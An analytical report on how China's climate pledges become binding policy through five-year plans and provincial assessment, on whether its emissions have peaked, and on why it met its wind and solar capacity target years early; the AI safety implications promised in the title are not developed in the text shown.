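# China's record of keeping its climate and other non-military pledges, and what it implies for its AI safety statements

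## How does a Chinese pledge become policy, and how can one judge whether it was kept?

China's leaders have made many public promises to the rest of the world on climate, trade, health, drugs and aid, and since 2023 they have also made statements about AI safety. Most of these are declaratory pledges, meaning public statements of what a government will or will not do, which no outside body can enforce. Two popular summaries of the record are that China "under-promises and over-delivers" and that its pledges are empty. Both are claims about how often China keeps its pledges, so one can test them if one knows which officials have to act on a pledge and what would count as keeping it.

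China's climate pledges show the process most clearly because many of the documents are public. In September 2020 Xi Jinping, China's president and head of the ruling Communist Party, addressed the United Nations General Assembly by video. He said that China aims to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak before 2030 and to reach carbon neutrality, when removals balance remaining emissions, before 2060, according to China Daily's *Xi announces China aims to achieve carbon neutrality before 2060*. UN News' *‘Enhance solidarity’ to fight COVID-19, Chinese President urges* (2020) gives the second deadline as "by 2060". This small difference could matter to anyone judging whether China kept the pledge, as could the verb, since "aims to" commits a government to less than "will".

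### Who can make a promise, and how much it weighs

A sentence from the top leader in a speech abroad carries great political authority but very little detail. Ministries are unlikely to contradict it openly, but they have not yet been ordered to carry it out. The nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan that each country files under the Paris Agreement, is more exact. China pledged in 2021 to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, to more than 65 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. Global Times' *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* (2026) reports that its NDC for 2035 adds a cut of 7 to 10 percent in net greenhouse gas emissions from their peak. Outsiders can check the results against these numbers and deadlines, but they cannot punish a failure.

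Within China, the five-year plan is the central document. According to Heilmann and Melton's *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (2013), the Party's Central Committee approves brief guidelines in the autumn, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves a longer outline the following March. Over the next five years, officials write thousands of sub-plans that turn the outline into instructions for provinces, cities and counties. Heilmann and Melton dispute the common view that Chinese planning became a relic or a symbolic gesture once markets took over. Their evidence stops in 2012, but the system they describe is recognisably the one that produced the 2026–2030 plan.

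Documents on single topics fill in the rest, and officials can tell much about a document's force from its type. Patel (2026), in *Q&A: China's leadership calls for 'strict control' of fossil fuels*, illustrates this with two texts that the general offices of the Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a day apart in April 2026. The "opinions" on saving energy and cutting carbon set out broad principles and leave local officials discretion, while the "measures" for grading provinces on their carbon performance are binding.

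A document can be binding in this sense without being law. Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) lists what has legal force below statutes: administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the Premier signs into effect by order, and departmental rules, which department heads sign into effect the same way. The government's main climate document of 2026, *国务院关于印发《“十五五”碳达峰行动方案》的通知*, is instead a notice in which the State Council sends all provinces and ministries an action plan for carbon peaking and tells them to carry it out. Such a notice works mainly through the chain of command.

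Ministries are one level lower. In late July 2026 the environment ministry and 18 other departments issued a climate plan for 2026–2030. Carbon Brief's *Q&A: What is in China's new five-year plan for climate change?* found no major new targets in it. This is normal for a ministry-level plan, because a ministry can work out the details of what its superiors have decided but has little authority over other ministries of equal rank.

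### From a sentence to a quota

The drafters of a five-year plan turn a leader's aim into numerical targets, which are either binding or expected. Superiors hold officials responsible for meeting binding targets. An expected target (also translated as "anticipatory" or "indicative") is closer to a forecast that the government would like to see come true. Heilmann and Melton trace this distinction to the plan for 2006–2010. The government had given up compulsory economic targets by the end of the 1990s, and it then introduced binding targets for its own departments, especially in disputed fields such as pollution and land use. Planners regarded these targets as government "promises". In that plan, a 20 percent cut in energy use per unit of output was binding, but the target for economic growth was not.

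The plan for 2026–2030 still marks economic growth as anticipatory, but marks a 17 percent cut in carbon intensity and a 25 percent share for non-fossil energy as binding, according to the table of main goals reproduced in Patel's *Q&A: What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?* (2026). A target's inclusion in a plan is therefore little evidence that officials must meet it. MacroPolo's *The Post-Target Paradigm* (2021) classed almost all the socioeconomic indicators in the 2021–2025 plan as soft, meaning that there was no political mandate to meet them.

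A pledge can also change when it becomes a target. Xi spoke of total emissions, but the binding target limits emissions per unit of output, so officials can meet it while total emissions keep rising if the economy grows fast enough. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told Patel that the 17 percent target leaves room for emissions to grow by 3 to 6 percent over the five years.

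The next step is to divide the national targets among provinces. Under the April 2026 measures, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, had to lead the drafting of a national action plan, which the State Council issued in July. Each province must now write its own plan, with five-year and annual targets, for the central authorities to review. Provinces then adopt the national goals. For example, SMM's *Ningxia issues the "15th Five-Year" plan for building a Beautiful Ningxia* reports that the north-western region lists carbon intensity and the non-fossil share as binding indicators.

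The quotas differ by province. *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 provinces over the 2016–2020 plan. Most had to cut carbon intensity by at least the national target of 18 percent. Five poorer or more remote provinces had lower targets, but no target was below 12 percent. The country as a whole achieved a cut of 18.8 percent, yet by the paper's data, which differ from the official evaluations, only somewhat more than half of the provinces met their own targets. The country can meet its target even when many provinces miss theirs, because strong provinces make up for weak ones.

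Provincial officials have a career incentive to meet environmental targets. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* traces this incentive to the "target responsibility system", through which the Party has used performance evaluations to enforce environmental targets since the 2000s. Western governments, by contrast, usually write such targets into laws or regulations. The April 2026 measures apply the Chinese method to carbon, with five control indicators (total carbon emissions, carbon intensity, coal consumption, oil consumption and the non-fossil share) and nine supporting ones. According to Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026), a province that misses one control indicator or three supporting ones is rated "unqualified", and the ratings are used in evaluating and appointing its leaders.

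Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes assessment system for carbon peaking and carbon neutrality targets* describes the procedure. Provinces assess themselves, central departments evaluate them, and inspectors and third parties check on site. A province that fails has 30 working days to submit a correction plan, and officials who falsify data risk disciplinary action.

Opinions differ on how much this will change. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, approved the measures in February 2026, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2026). A Chinese expert cited in China Policy's *Carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials* calls this extremely rare in the climate field. Qin Qi, a colleague of Myllyvirta's, told Patel that the real step forward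 is judging each indicator pass or fail, because weak results can no longer be hidden in a broad score.

The Berlin think tank MERICS is sceptical. Its *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies, in which economic performance had the strongest correlation with promotion and environmental performance had only a secondary effect. MERICS therefore expects provincial leaders to keep putting growth first unless they see colleagues elsewhere punished. The new grading starts with the year 2026, so nobody can yet show that anyone has lost a job over a bad carbon grade. Outsiders may find it hard to tell even later because, as Qin notes, the measures rely more on internal mechanisms than on publishing results.

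Money and state firms are the last part of the chain. *5 year planning*, by chinapolicy, cites a description of fiscal and monetary policy as the main levers behind the plan, and Heilmann and Melton quote a former premier, Wen Jiabao, as saying that no investment project would be approved unless it was in a multiyear programme. The state also owns the largest banks, and the Party controls the appointment of the heads of major state companies, so a goal in the plan can influence lending and investment without any new law. State Grid, the largest grid operator, had built 45 ultra-high-voltage power lines by the end of 2025 and plans another 15 by 2030, when the plan ends.

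### Outcome and effort

Whether a pledge came true and whether the government worked for it are separate matters, and they need separate marks. For the outcome, five verdicts are enough:

- Met early: the promised result arrived in an earlier year than the deadline.
- Met: it arrived by the deadline, on the meaning that an ordinary listener would have given the words at the time.
- Met in part or on a narrow reading: some of it arrived, or all of it did but only under a favourable definition, for instance one that the government changed along the way.
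- Missed: the deadline passed and the result fell short.
- Not yet testable: the deadline lies ahead, or the words contain nothing that an outsider could measure.

The 2020 pledge to peak carbon emissions formally belongs in the last group, whatever the current emissions trend. A carbon peak is the year after which emissions never again exceed their earlier maximum, so only data from later years can confirm it.

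Chinese agencies measure most of the results themselves and can change the method, so whether a pledge was kept can depend on whose figures one uses. For 2021–2025 the government had a target of cutting carbon intensity by 18 percent. It reports a cut of 17.7 percent, just short of the target, while Myllyvirta, using the older method, had calculated 12 percent, a third short of it.

Sometimes China publishes no figures. In December 2018 the head of the NDRC said that China was behind on four of the 25 major goals in its 2016–2020 plan, including research spending and the clean-up of badly polluted water. *China Behind on Four Major Components of Five Year Plan* (Zhao, 2018) added that no data on final targets or national progress were public. Officials do admit shortfalls, but outsiders may have to rely on their word for how large the shortfalls are.

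One can judge effort by whether the government has assigned an agency to do the work, issued a rule that officials must follow, committed money or staff, and attached a penalty to failure. Xi's statement in 2020 came with none of these. By the autumn of 2026 the peak pledge had an agency (the NDRC), a rule (the April measures) and a penalty (the "unqualified" rating and its consequences). Money is less settled. Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) mentions increased financial backing, and Climate Cooperation China's *China sets out how it intends to peak carbon emissions before 2030* adds that the government will set up a national low-carbon transition fund, which is still only a pledge.

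A province can work hard and still miss its target, or meet it without much effort. Guangxi, in the south, failed its energy-intensity quota for 2016–2020, according to Li and colleagues. Yet it raised its non-fossil share to 26 percent, against a national target of 15.9 percent, and its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by 2 percent while those of most provinces rose. The quota counted clean energy as well as dirty, so Guangxi got little credit for its clean power.

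A government can also meet a pledge by doing nothing new, so it is useful to estimate additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the pledge. If a town promises 1,000 new trees and a timber firm had already contracted to plant 900 of them, only 100 are additional. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge, so an analyst has to estimate it, usually from the earlier trend.

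The 65 percent pledge shows how much depends on that estimate. MERICS argues that China can probably reach it without significant extra effort, because by 2020 carbon intensity was already 48 percent below the 2005 level. At its average 2005–2020 pace of decline, about 4.3 percent a year, intensity would have been roughly 66 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. But the decline slowed after 2020. Patel reports that, on the original method, China would have needed a further cut of 23 percent in 2026–2030, and that Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the lower target of 17 percent as a sign of how difficult the goal has become. MERICS reasoned from the 2020 figure, and its conclusion now looks too optimistic. But it fairly described the pledge when Chinese leaders made it, which is when one should judge how much they were promising.

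### Promises to stop and promises to build

A restraint pledge is a promise to stop or limit something that the country's own firms or agencies want to do, such as building whaling ships. A build-out pledge is a promise to build, buy or fund more of something, such as fifty new lighthouses. People at home gain contracts from a build-out pledge but lose something under a restraint pledge. This difference may help explain which pledges China keeps, but judging how much it explains requires evidence on each pledge.

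Officials already write the two kinds of pledge differently. In the July 2026 action plan, the State Council set figures for most of what it wants built: at least 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 (a gigawatt is about the output of one large coal unit), around 100 zero-carbon industrial parks, and around 500 zero-carbon factories. For coal power, it asked officials to control capacity and generation "reasonably" and gave no figure. The pattern has exceptions. The same plan orders the removal of all small coal boilers, meaning those producing up to ten tonnes of steam an hour.

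Some pledges mix these kinds. The 2020 pledge to peak emissions is worded as a restraint pledge, but a country can reach a peak by building so much clean power that demand for coal falls. Whether such a pledge was kept is therefore weaker evidence of the government's willingness to restrain its own industries than the wording suggests.

### Choosing the cases

To use China's past pledges to forecast whether it will keep a new one, an analyst needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their success rate helps predict the outcome. Most of the disagreement over whether China keeps its word is about which cases belong in that set, and it is easy to choose them badly.

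Counting only famous pledges is one way to misjudge a government's record. A promise becomes famous because it turned out spectacularly well or badly, or because someone with a case to make keeps repeating it, so the success rate among famous promises mostly reflects who chose them. Vague pledges can also mislead. If a government promises to "promote" or "strengthen" something, almost any later activity will fit the words, and an analyst who marks all such promises as kept will find a high success rate whatever the government did. When a pledge's deadline has not yet come, admirers tend to count it as on track to succeed, while critics tend to count it as a likely failure.

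A country's record of keeping pledges can look better or worse depending on how one counts pledges that are vague or not yet due. Suppose a hypothetical country has made 40 pledges, of which it has met 10 and missed 10, while 8 are too vague to test and 12 are not yet due. Its success rate on the pledges that are due and testable is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Counting the vague ones as kept raises the rate to 18 out of 28, or 64 percent, and also counting those not yet due as kept raises it to 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Excluding the vague ones and counting those not yet due as broken lowers it to 10 out of 32, or 31 percent.

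## Is China on course to peak its emissions before 2030 and reach neutrality by 2060?

Admirers and critics count China's three headline climate pledges differently because none is due yet, but analysts have gathered enough data since 2024 to judge how each is going.

The oldest of these pledges is to peak carbon dioxide emissions. In a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014, China said it intended to peak "around 2030". In September 2020 Xi changed "around" to "before", which made the pledge stricter. A peak in 2031 would have met the 2014 version, but the 2020 version requires one by 2029. Neither version sets a level, so emissions could rise by any amount until 2029 without breaking the pledge. The government filed its updated plan for 2030 with the UN on 28 October 2021, according to *China* (2025), an assessment by the research group Climate Action Tracker, which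 rates countries' climate targets. The pledge of carbon neutrality before 2060 sets no path from the peak to neutrality, and its wording does not specify whether methane and other gases count.

In September 2025, Xi told a UN climate summit that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, and would try to do better. This was China's first target to cover all greenhouse gases and all sectors. But Xi did not give the year or level of the peak, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. Because the target is for net emissions, the government can also subtract the carbon that China's forests absorb.

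### Emissions since 2024

The most frequent estimates come from Myllyvirta's team at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). China's latest national emissions inventory is for 2021, so the team works from official and commercial figures on fuel production, trade, stocks and cement output. It totals emissions over the latest 12 months to smooth out seasonal swings, and on that measure they peaked in about March 2024.

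Emissions in 2024 as a whole were still 0.8 percent higher than in 2023, because the rebound from the Covid lockdowns continued into January and February, according to Carbon Brief's *Record surge of clean energy in 2024 halts China’s CO2 rise*. *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates a fall of 0.3 percent for 2025. In 2026, emissions rose 2 percent on a year earlier in the first quarter and fell 1 percent in the second, according to *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026). *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, November 2026) reports a fall of 3.1 percent in the third quarter, the largest since the lockdowns of 2022.

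The other main source is the Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists that publishes a yearly account of the world's emissions. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that China's fossil CO2 emissions will fall 0.9 percent for the full year, after two years of low growth.

| Change in China's CO2 emissions on a year earlier | Myllyvirta and colleagues at CREA | Global Carbon Project |
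| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | +0.8% | low growth |
| 2025 | −0.3% | low growth |
| January to September 2026 | −0.5% | no estimate |
| Full year 2026 | no estimate | −0.9% (projection) |

The two sources agree that emissions have barely changed for two years and are falling in 2026. They disagree about whether emissions rose or fell slightly in 2025, and so about whether the highest calendar year so far is 2025 or 2024. Chinese state media have reported both accounts. Global Times (2026) reported a Chinese industry body's estimate that emissions fell by 0.5 percent in 2025, and a few days later China Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026) repeated the Global Carbon Project's account of two years of slow growth.

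The disagreement is small enough for differences in method to explain it. CREA estimates that in 2025 China's emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1 percent but its emissions from cement fell by 7 percent, which made the total fall. An analyst who treats cement a little differently could easily find growth. The Global Carbon Project's scientists now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide as it ages than they had assumed. Largely for that reason, in 2026 they raised their figures for past global emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). China makes more than half of the world's cement, so much of the revision probably falls on China.

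Climate Action Tracker has moved its estimate of the peak earlier. In June 2025, Climate Action Tracker (2025) expected a plateau until about 2028 in its conservative scenario. By the July 2026 edition of its *China*, the group thought that greenhouse gas emissions might already have peaked in 2025, at 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other gases to their warming effect). In November 2026 it put the peak in carbon dioxide alone at March 2024. It cites Myllyvirta for that date, so its agreement with CREA is not independent confirmation.

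### Has the peak passed?

Analysts have seen signs of a Chinese emissions peak before. Emissions were roughly level from about 2013 to 2016, and some researchers concluded that they had peaked, but they later rose well above that level. In November 2021, Myllyvirta (2021), in *China's CO2 emissions see first quarterly fall since post-lockdown surge*, reported a fall of about 0.5 percent in the third quarter and raised the possibility of an early peak. Emissions fell by 8 percent in the second quarter of 2022, during the lockdowns, but then rose to a new maximum in early 2024.

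The latest plateau deserves to be taken more seriously because, by Myllyvirta's account, it was the first on record that did not coincide with a slowdown in energy demand. In 2025, electricity demand grew by 520 terawatt-hours, while output from solar, wind and nuclear plants grew by about 530. Myllyvirta (2025), in *Clean energy just put China’s CO2 emissions into reverse for first time*, found that emissions fell 1.6 percent in the first quarter of that year despite rapid growth in power demand. In the earlier plateaus, emissions could rise again as soon as the economy picked up, but a recovery alone is not enough to raise them if clean power grows faster than demand.

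The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. Emissions rose in the first quarter although the country had more wind and solar capacity than ever, because grid operators switched off more of it, a practice known as curtailment. Coal power prices and the volumes carried on long-distance lines are fixed months ahead, so neither the plants nor the lines adjust much when the wind blows. Myllyvirta calculates that without the extra curtailment and unusually poor wind, emissions from power generation would have fallen in the first half of the year. This explanation is reassuring if the government fixes the grid rules, but in August it loosened the limits on curtailment again, to as much as 15 percent in some provinces.

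Then the war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and China's oil use fell by 9 percent in the second quarter. Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Before the war Sinopec, the country's largest refiner, had forecast drops of 6 percent in diesel use and 5 percent in petrol use for the year. But growth in electric vehicles explains only about a third of the fall in oil use in the first half. The rest came from slower growth in chemicals and from people and businesses cutting back. Myllyvirta told AFP that oil use will rebound somewhat if prices come down, though he thinks it had very probably peaked before the war, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026).

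How much of the 2026 fall will last therefore depends on which fuel caused it. The Global Carbon Project expects oil emissions to fall by 4.6 percent over the year and coal emissions to rise by 0.3 percent, which makes the decline look mostly like an effect of the war. CREA's third-quarter figures are more encouraging, since coal use fell by 3 percent, helped by lower curtailment and slower growth in power demand. Part of that was due to the weather, as the summer was cooler than in 2025 and people needed less air conditioning (We Demain, *Émissions de CO₂*, 2026).

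Weak construction has also held emissions down. China's cement output in 2025 was the lowest since 2010, and in 2026 it fell by 8 percent in the first quarter and 9 percent in the second. Climate Action Tracker attributes the lower emissions from cement and steel mainly to weak demand, with little change in how factories make either material. The long property slump may well be permanent, so these emissions may not return, but a large stimulus could bring some of them back. Hopes of stimulus alone pushed up industrial coal use at the end of 2024.

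The chemical industry's emissions grew by 12 percent in 2025, as companies turned more coal into plastics and fuels. Myllyvirta estimates that without that growth, national emissions would have fallen by about 2 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Growth in the industry's coal use slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 8 percent in the second, partly because existing plants were already running near capacity, and slowed further in the third.

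Chaining together CREA's published changes gives a rough estimate that emissions in the 12 months to September 2026 were a little over 1 percent below their early-2024 peak. A single year of 2 percent growth would be enough to set a new record. Government targets leave room for such a year, as Myllyvirta's reading of the 17 percent carbon-intensity target showed. CREA's *China's Climate Transition* (2025) had already warned that weak targets were raising the risk of a rebound.

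### Why confirmation takes years

A rebound would not by itself break the pledge. If emissions grew again in 2027 and 2028, passed the 2024 level, and then declined for good, the peak would have come in 2028, a year ahead of the deadline. The pledge fails only if emissions in 2030 or a later year exceed those of every earlier year. Failure is therefore fairly unlikely after a plateau of more than two years, but nobody can strictly rule it out until the figures for 2030 and a few years beyond are in.

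Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, said of the 2026 figures that one year's drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, told We Demain that he hopes China has peaked but is not yet sure, and that confirming it takes five years of data. Counted from early 2024, those five years end in 2029. Philippe Ciais, a French climate scientist, added that emissions could rise again if orders for Chinese goods recover.

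Revisions to past data are another reason to wait. Emissions have changed by only about 1 percent since 2024, so a small correction to coal statistics or to the assumed carbon content of fuels can move the estimated peak by a year. An official inventory for the disputed years would resolve some of the uncertainty, but the Chinese government has not yet published one.

### What can one say about 2060?

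Current emissions give almost no indication of whether China will be carbon neutral before 2060, because the present plateau could be the start of either a steep decline or a long stagnation. Climate Action Tracker rates the target's design as "poor" because the long-term strategy China filed in 2021 does not meet most of the tracker's criteria for good practice.

The Chinese government estimates that the country's forests and grasslands absorb over 1.2 billion tonnes a year, and it projects that they will offset more than half of what China still emits in 2060. If they keep absorbing about that much, remaining emissions could be at most about 2.4 billion tonnes, roughly a sixth of today's total. Scientists disagree about how much carbon the forests absorb, so whether China is judged to have reached neutrality may depend partly on whose figures are used. China would also have to capture much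 of what its forests and grasslands don't offset. At the end of 2024 its carbon-capture projects could handle 4 million tonnes a year, while the country emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

A rule that binds future governments and costs industry something now would be better evidence than the emissions curve. One example would be a statute that contains the 2060 date and limits for the years before it, as Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 did for its 2050 target. China has so far carried out its climate policy through notices and plans, which are easier to revise. Another example would be absolute caps on emissions from power, steel or chemicals. In his March 2026 report to the legislature, Premier Li Qiang promised that China would start controlling its total emissions as well as their intensity, according to Energy Connects' *China Sets Cautious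 Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms*. The central government now grades provinces on their total carbon emissions, which is a step towards such caps. The effect depends on how tight the provincial targets turn out to be.

A cap would matter most in China's national emissions trading system, in which firms must hand in a permit for every tonne they emit and can buy and sell permits. The system began with power plants in 2021. In 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium, which brought in more than 1,300 large emitters and raised coverage to over 60 percent of national carbon dioxide emissions, according to the November 2026 edition of Climate Action Tracker's *China*. But the system has no binding cap. The government gives away most permits free and in proportion to output, so a steelworks that produces more steel receives more permits.

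Trading in China's carbon market is also light. In the record year, firms traded 235 million tonnes of permits for 2.2 billion dollars, or about 9 dollars a tonne. That volume was about 3 percent of the emissions covered. The government plans to cover all major emissions-intensive industries by 2027 and to introduce a cap, with some permits sold at auction, by 2030. Only a cap below what firms would otherwise emit would force cuts, and setting one would be the strongest early sign that the government means to reach neutrality.

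### The dispute over the 2035 target

Analysts often say China would need to cut emissions by about 30 percent by 2035 to be in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C, far more than the 7 to 10 percent it has pledged. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining global carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and China emits about 12 billion a year. Even if China's carbon dioxide emissions fall by 10 percent by 2035, China alone would use roughly 70 percent of that budget by then.

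Critics also say that the target requires little beyond what is already happening. Climate Action Tracker's *China's new target unlikely to drive down emissions* made this point in its title in September 2025. Those who expect China to beat the target agree but are less worried. Clean-energy growth has exceeded official targets by a wide margin for years, and in 2024 China passed its 2030 goals for renewable capacity and forest growth. They think that Chinese leaders publish targets they are certain to reach, and that the actual course of emissions depends on investment.

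Climate Action Tracker's projections partly support both positions. In November 2026 its conservative scenario put 2035 emissions only 5 percent below their peak, which would miss the target. The group had judged in July that China would need additional policies to reach the target in that scenario. Its optimistic scenario assumed that China meets its newer renewable energy goals, and put emissions a further 18 percent lower, or about 22 percent below the peak. That would be about twice the targeted cut but still short of 30 percent. The critics are therefore right that the target is too weak for 1.5°C, but China could still miss it.

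The target is harder to judge than these percentages suggest because it has no stated baseline. In July Climate Action Tracker put the peak at 14.8 billion tonnes and calculated that the target implied 13.7 billion in 2035. By November it had revised its historical data, and its new figures imply a peak of about 15.7 billion, which a 7 percent cut would reduce to 14.6 billion. The same pledge now permits almost a billion tonnes a year more, although China has not changed it. The revision is nearly as large as a 7 percent cut, which is about one billion tonnes. Forests add to the uncertainty, because each extra 100 million tonnes that officials report as absorbed would supply about a tenth of that cut.

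### Verdicts

- Peak in carbon dioxide emissions before 2030: not yet testable. The likeliest final verdict is "met early", with 2024 or 2025 as the peak year. A rebound that ends by 2029 would still make it "met", and a new maximum in 2030 or later would make it "missed".
- Carbon neutrality before 2060: not yet testable, and it will remain so for decades. A binding cap in the trading system by 2030 would raise the odds, and another delay to the cap would lower them.
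- Net greenhouse gas emissions 7 to 10 percent below peak by 2035: not yet testable. China will probably meet it if clean power keeps growing faster than energy demand, but an outsider can score it only after the government states the peak level from which it is counting.

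## Why did China beat its renewable-energy targets by years?

China's three headline emissions pledges can't be judged yet, but it has already met its pledge on wind and solar power. In *President Xi's speech at Climate Ambition Summit 2020*, Xi promised that by 2030 China would bring its combined wind and solar capacity "to over 1.2 billion kilowatts" (1,200 GW), and added that "China always honors its commitments". Capacity reached 1,206 GW at the end of July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *China Hits Xi Jinping's Renewable Power Target Six Years Early* (2024), almost six and a half years before the deadline at the end of 2030.

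China's record on renewable-energy targets is probably the best single case for the claim that it under-promises and over-delivers. How much the record supports that claim depends on how hard the targets were to meet and whether officials knew at the time that they were easy.

### How demanding was the target?

At the end of 2020 China had 282 GW of wind and 253 GW of solar, or 535 GW in total, according to Enerdata's *China added 120 GW of new wind and solar capacity in 2020*. It needed to add about 67 GW a year to reach 1,200 GW by the end of 2030. It has added at least 100 GW in every full year since 2020.

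| Capacity added (GW) | Wind | Solar | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| 2020 | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| 2021 | 48 | 55 | 102 |
| 2022 | 38 | 87 | 125 |
| 2023 | 76 | 217 | 293 |
| 2024 | 80 | 277 | 357 |
| 2025 | 119 | 315 | 434 |
| January to September 2026 | about 60 | 111 | about 170 |

The figures originally come from the National Energy Administration (NEA), which oversees the energy sector, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. Renewable Energy Institute's *China surpasses 2030 renewable energy goals years ahead of schedule* gives the figures for 2024, and pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025, a record year.

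Comparing the pledge with the 120 GW added in 2020 would be a little unfair, because most of that capacity had not yet appeared in the statistics when Xi spoke on 12 December. By the end of November, China had reported only about 50 GW for the year, according to BloombergQuint's *China Blows Past Clean Energy Record With Wind Capacity Jump*. Nearly 70 GW more came in December, mostly wind, as developers hurried to finish before a subsidy for onshore wind expired. Based on the figures available when Xi spoke, meeting the pledge required about 74 GW a year, compared with 56 GW added in 2019.

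The target looked like a modest acceleration. Myllyvirta (2020), in *China's new 2030 targets promise more low-carbon power than meets the eye*, calculated that China would have about 1,100 GW by 2030 if it kept building at its average 2015–2020 rate. The pledge was about 100 GW higher.

But another promise in the same speech required far more wind and solar power. Xi said that non-fossil sources would supply around 25 percent of China's primary energy by 2030, up from about 16 percent in 2020. Growth in hydropower and nuclear power was slowing, so wind and solar had to fill most of the gap, and Myllyvirta estimated that this would take 1,600 to 1,800 GW. Officials who meant to keep the 25 percent pledge must therefore have expected to beat the capacity pledge by a third to a half.

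### Why companies built so much

China was interested in these industries before it made its climate pledges. Isabel Hilton, the editor of China Dialogue, wrote in East Asia Forum that by about 2011 the old growth model was failing, with thin margins, rising debt and labour that was no longer cheap. The government wanted to move into more valuable products, and low-carbon technology offered that along with cleaner air.

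Guaranteed prices were a major reason China beat its targets by years. Until 2025, owners of new wind and solar farms could generally sell their power at a fixed price, so they knew their revenue years in advance and banks could lend against it. State-owned power companies built many of the largest projects with cheap loans from state-owned banks. Provinces competed for equipment factories by offering land, tax breaks and credit, and attracted more factories than the market could support. Solar panels roughly halved in price during 2023, and China's solar additions more than doubled that year.

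In February 2025 the central government told provinces to write new pricing rules, and from June new projects had to compete in auctions and sell their power on the market. Developers rushed to connect before the change. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, linked the switch to an unprecedented boom in the first half of 2025, according to China Daily. The boom then ended, and in the first nine months of 2026 China added 110.83 GW of solar, 54 percent less than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

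Large state-planned projects depend less on these price rules. The government is building megabases, which are groups of wind and solar farms in the northern and north-western deserts, and long-distance lines to carry their power to eastern cities. Xiao (2026), in *China's 15th five-year renewable energy plan targets 370GW new solar PV*, reports that the latest plan includes 370 GW of new wind and solar in the northern regions. The IEA has raised its forecast for onshore wind, partly because of the megabases, but cut its forecast for solar.

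Energy security is another motive. In 2024 Xi called developing new energy "the way out" of China's energy difficulties, according to Qin and Shearer (2026), in *Built for backup, contracted to run*. Gulf oil and gas have since become harder to get, which strengthens his argument. The crisis has also increased foreign demand for Chinese equipment. Patel and Liu (2026), in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?*, report that clean-technology exports have surged since the Strait of Hormuz closed, despite tariffs and other barriers in the US, the EU and elsewhere.

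### Caution or surprise?

One explanation is that Chinese leaders chose a target they were sure to beat. Hilton wrote in 2020 that China usually favours "a modest promise easily kept" over a bolder one it might miss. She was writing about the pledge to peak emissions, but the description fits the capacity pledge at least as well. Myllyvirta noted at the time that China had always exceeded its wind and solar targets by a wide margin, and asked why officials had "lowballed" this one. He suggested that the nuclear, hydro, wind and solar industries were still competing for shares of the next five-year plan, and that a low figure left the planners free to decide. Chinese officials were also arguing about how much variable power the grid could absorb. On this account, the low number came more from bureaucratic caution than from a wish to impress foreigners later.

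Outsiders also anticipated the overshoot. In early 2021, the Danish Energy Agency's *China could reach 2030-renewable energy target faster than expected* based its projection on modelling from a Chinese-Danish project.

The other explanation is that solar power became cheap much faster than Beijing had planned for. RenewEconomy's *China delivers a surprise 2020 renewable boom but it may not last* doubted in early 2021 that the previous year's pace would continue, and combined additions of wind and solar did fall in 2021. The forecasts of a Chinese think-tank with government ties are better evidence, because it had no reason to keep them close to the official target. It expected 1,025 GW of solar and 800 GW of wind by 2030, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Wind and Solar benchmarks for a 1.5°C world*. That total of 1,825 GW was about 50% above the pledge, so people close to the government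 did expect to beat it. Yet China reached 1,840 GW at the end of 2025, five years earlier than forecast. Solar accounted for all of this lead, since wind had reached only 640 GW, still below its 2030 forecast.

By a rough calculation, perhaps two-thirds of the lead was foreseeable when Xi spoke, and the solar boom supplied the rest. If capacity had risen in a straight line from 535 GW in 2020 to Myllyvirta's 1,600 to 1,800 GW in 2030, it would have passed 1,200 GW between the spring of 2026 and the spring of 2027, about four years ahead of the deadline. It actually passed that level about two years before that. The straight line is crude, and if planners expected construction to speed up late in the decade, the foreseeable part was smaller.

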